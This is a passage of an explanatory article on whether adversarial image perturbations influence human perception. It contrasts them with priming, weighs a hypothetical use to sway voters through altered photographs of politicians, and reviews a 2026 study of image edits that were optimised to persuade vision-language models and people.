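To look for unconscious processing, researchers could add an indirect task. They might briefly show an image of an omelette perturbed toward "cat" or "truck", then a clear photograph of a cat or a truck for participants to name as quickly as possible. If response times predicted the direction of the perturbation better than participants' direct choices did, this would suggest an influence that people cannot report. To compare the two tasks, researchers would need to use the same images and similar numbers of trials, and put both results on a common scale.

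### How the adversarial effect differs from priming

| | Masked priming of quick responses | Priming of later behaviour | Paired adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people see | A stimulus hidden by a mask | Often words or objects in plain view | Two altered photographs that stay on the screen |
| What they respond to | A different, visible stimulus | A later choice or situation | The altered photographs |
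| What determines the expected direction | The meaning of the hidden stimulus | The meaning of the words or objects | A network's scores |
| When researchers measure the effect | Within about a second | Usually minutes later | While the images are in view |
| Replication | Good for simple responses | Often poor | Repeated by the original team |

In the paired-image experiments, people judge the image that contains the perturbation, so no influence from an earlier stimulus has to last until the response. This makes the task closer to an ordinary test of fine visual discrimination than to priming. Priming studies are therefore weak evidence for or against the 2023 results, whether they failed to replicate, as with slower walking, or succeeded, as with masked numbers.

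Veerabadran and colleagues name two differences between adversarial perturbations and priming. First, people may take a perturbation for noise, whereas most priming uses meaningful words or pictures. This makes the effect more surprising and could make the influence harder to notice and correct. Second, and more important in their view, an attacker can aim a perturbation at a specific effect, though priming is often targeted too, as when researchers flash the name of one drink. The use of a network to design the stimulus automatically for each image is new, and would make it easy to alter very large numbers of images.

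### Photographs of politicians

Both papers use a politician's photograph as an example of how someone might exploit such perturbations. Elsayed and colleagues imagine altering the photograph to make the politician seem unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy, and so affect an election. Veerabadran and colleagues more cautiously suggest that an attack might make a politician look more like a cat or a dog. They leave open whether it could also change how trustworthy the politician seems, and state that they did not directly test practical effects.

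The experiments all concern categories of objects and animals. To make a face look more trustworthy, an attacker would need a network that predicts how people judge faces, and the perturbation would then have to transfer to people. Researchers could train such a network on human ratings, but success with objects and animals does not show that the attack would work on judgments of faces.

Voters would also normally see only one version of the photograph, whereas the paired-image experiments could measure a tiny influence because they showed two. Trustworthiness ratings may be easier to shift than object names, since no rating is plainly correct and people can rate in small steps. A test could show each participant one version of a face (a more trustworthy version, a less trustworthy version, or a flipped control) and compare the average ratings.

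The influence would then have to last until the vote. Both teams recorded answers immediately, so their results don't show whether it lasts until the next day. Talbot and colleagues found that training with enhanced images improved people's later accuracy on unaltered ones, but those participants had deliberately practised the task, whereas a voter would only glance at a campaign photograph.

Veerabadran and colleagues argue that a weak effect on individuals can be reliable across a population. They are right, but as the birth weights show, averaging over more people makes an effect easier to detect but doesn't make it larger. Suppose, very generously, that a photograph shifted each voter's preference as much as the smallest perturbations shifted choices between images. Support for a candidate would rise from 50% to about 52% in an evenly split group, but only to about 95.5% in a group where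 95% already supported the candidate.

Changes of this size could decide a close election, so the warning can't be dismissed just because the effect is small. But the warning assumes that the effect would carry over from the laboratory to voting, and attempts at subliminal persuasion in politics offer little support for that assumption. In 2000, a Republican advertisement showed the word "rats" for 30 milliseconds before the rest of the phrase "bureaucrats decide" appeared. Scientific American lists it among attempts by politicians and others that had no measurable success.

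### Openly edited images

Visible edits to a photograph can influence choices far more strongly. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) studied how an image's presentation affects vision-language models, which are AI systems that interpret both pictures and text. The images showed products, houses, hotels and job candidates. An image-editing model first made each picture more appealing, following a simple instruction to keep the subject the same. Three methods then improved the editing instructions over many rounds, using another model's judgments as feedback.

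The team also tested 154 people online. On each trial, participants chose between two images, so they would pick a version with no advantage about half the time.

| Optimisation method | Original image chosen | After one edit | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualTextGrad | 30% | 62% | 62% |
| VisualFeedbackDescent | 30% | 56% | 68% |
| Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization | 29% | 59% | 66% |

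The optimised images won more than twice as often as the originals, but most of the gain came from the first edit, before any model had given feedback. Only one of the three optimisation methods, VisualFeedbackDescent, produced a significant further gain. The results show that people like attractively edited pictures, but provide only limited evidence that optimising an image for a machine makes it more persuasive to people.

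Cherep and colleagues stress that their edits are not adversarial perturbations. Typical edits included warmer lighting and better furniture in hotels, tidier surroundings for houses, and formal business clothes for job candidates. Anyone can see these changes, and some are sensible reasons to choose the image. A traveller who prefers the room with better furniture has seen the picture correctly, although the picture may misrepresent the hotel.

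Of these examples, the job candidates are closest to the imagined politician, because participants had to form an impression of a person. The results suggest that a campaign could influence voters' impressions more easily with flattering light and a good suit than with an adversarial perturbation. The perturbation's main advantage would be that voters might not notice it, but people notice most perturbations once they reach about ε = 8, and at ε = 2 the measured effect is tiny.
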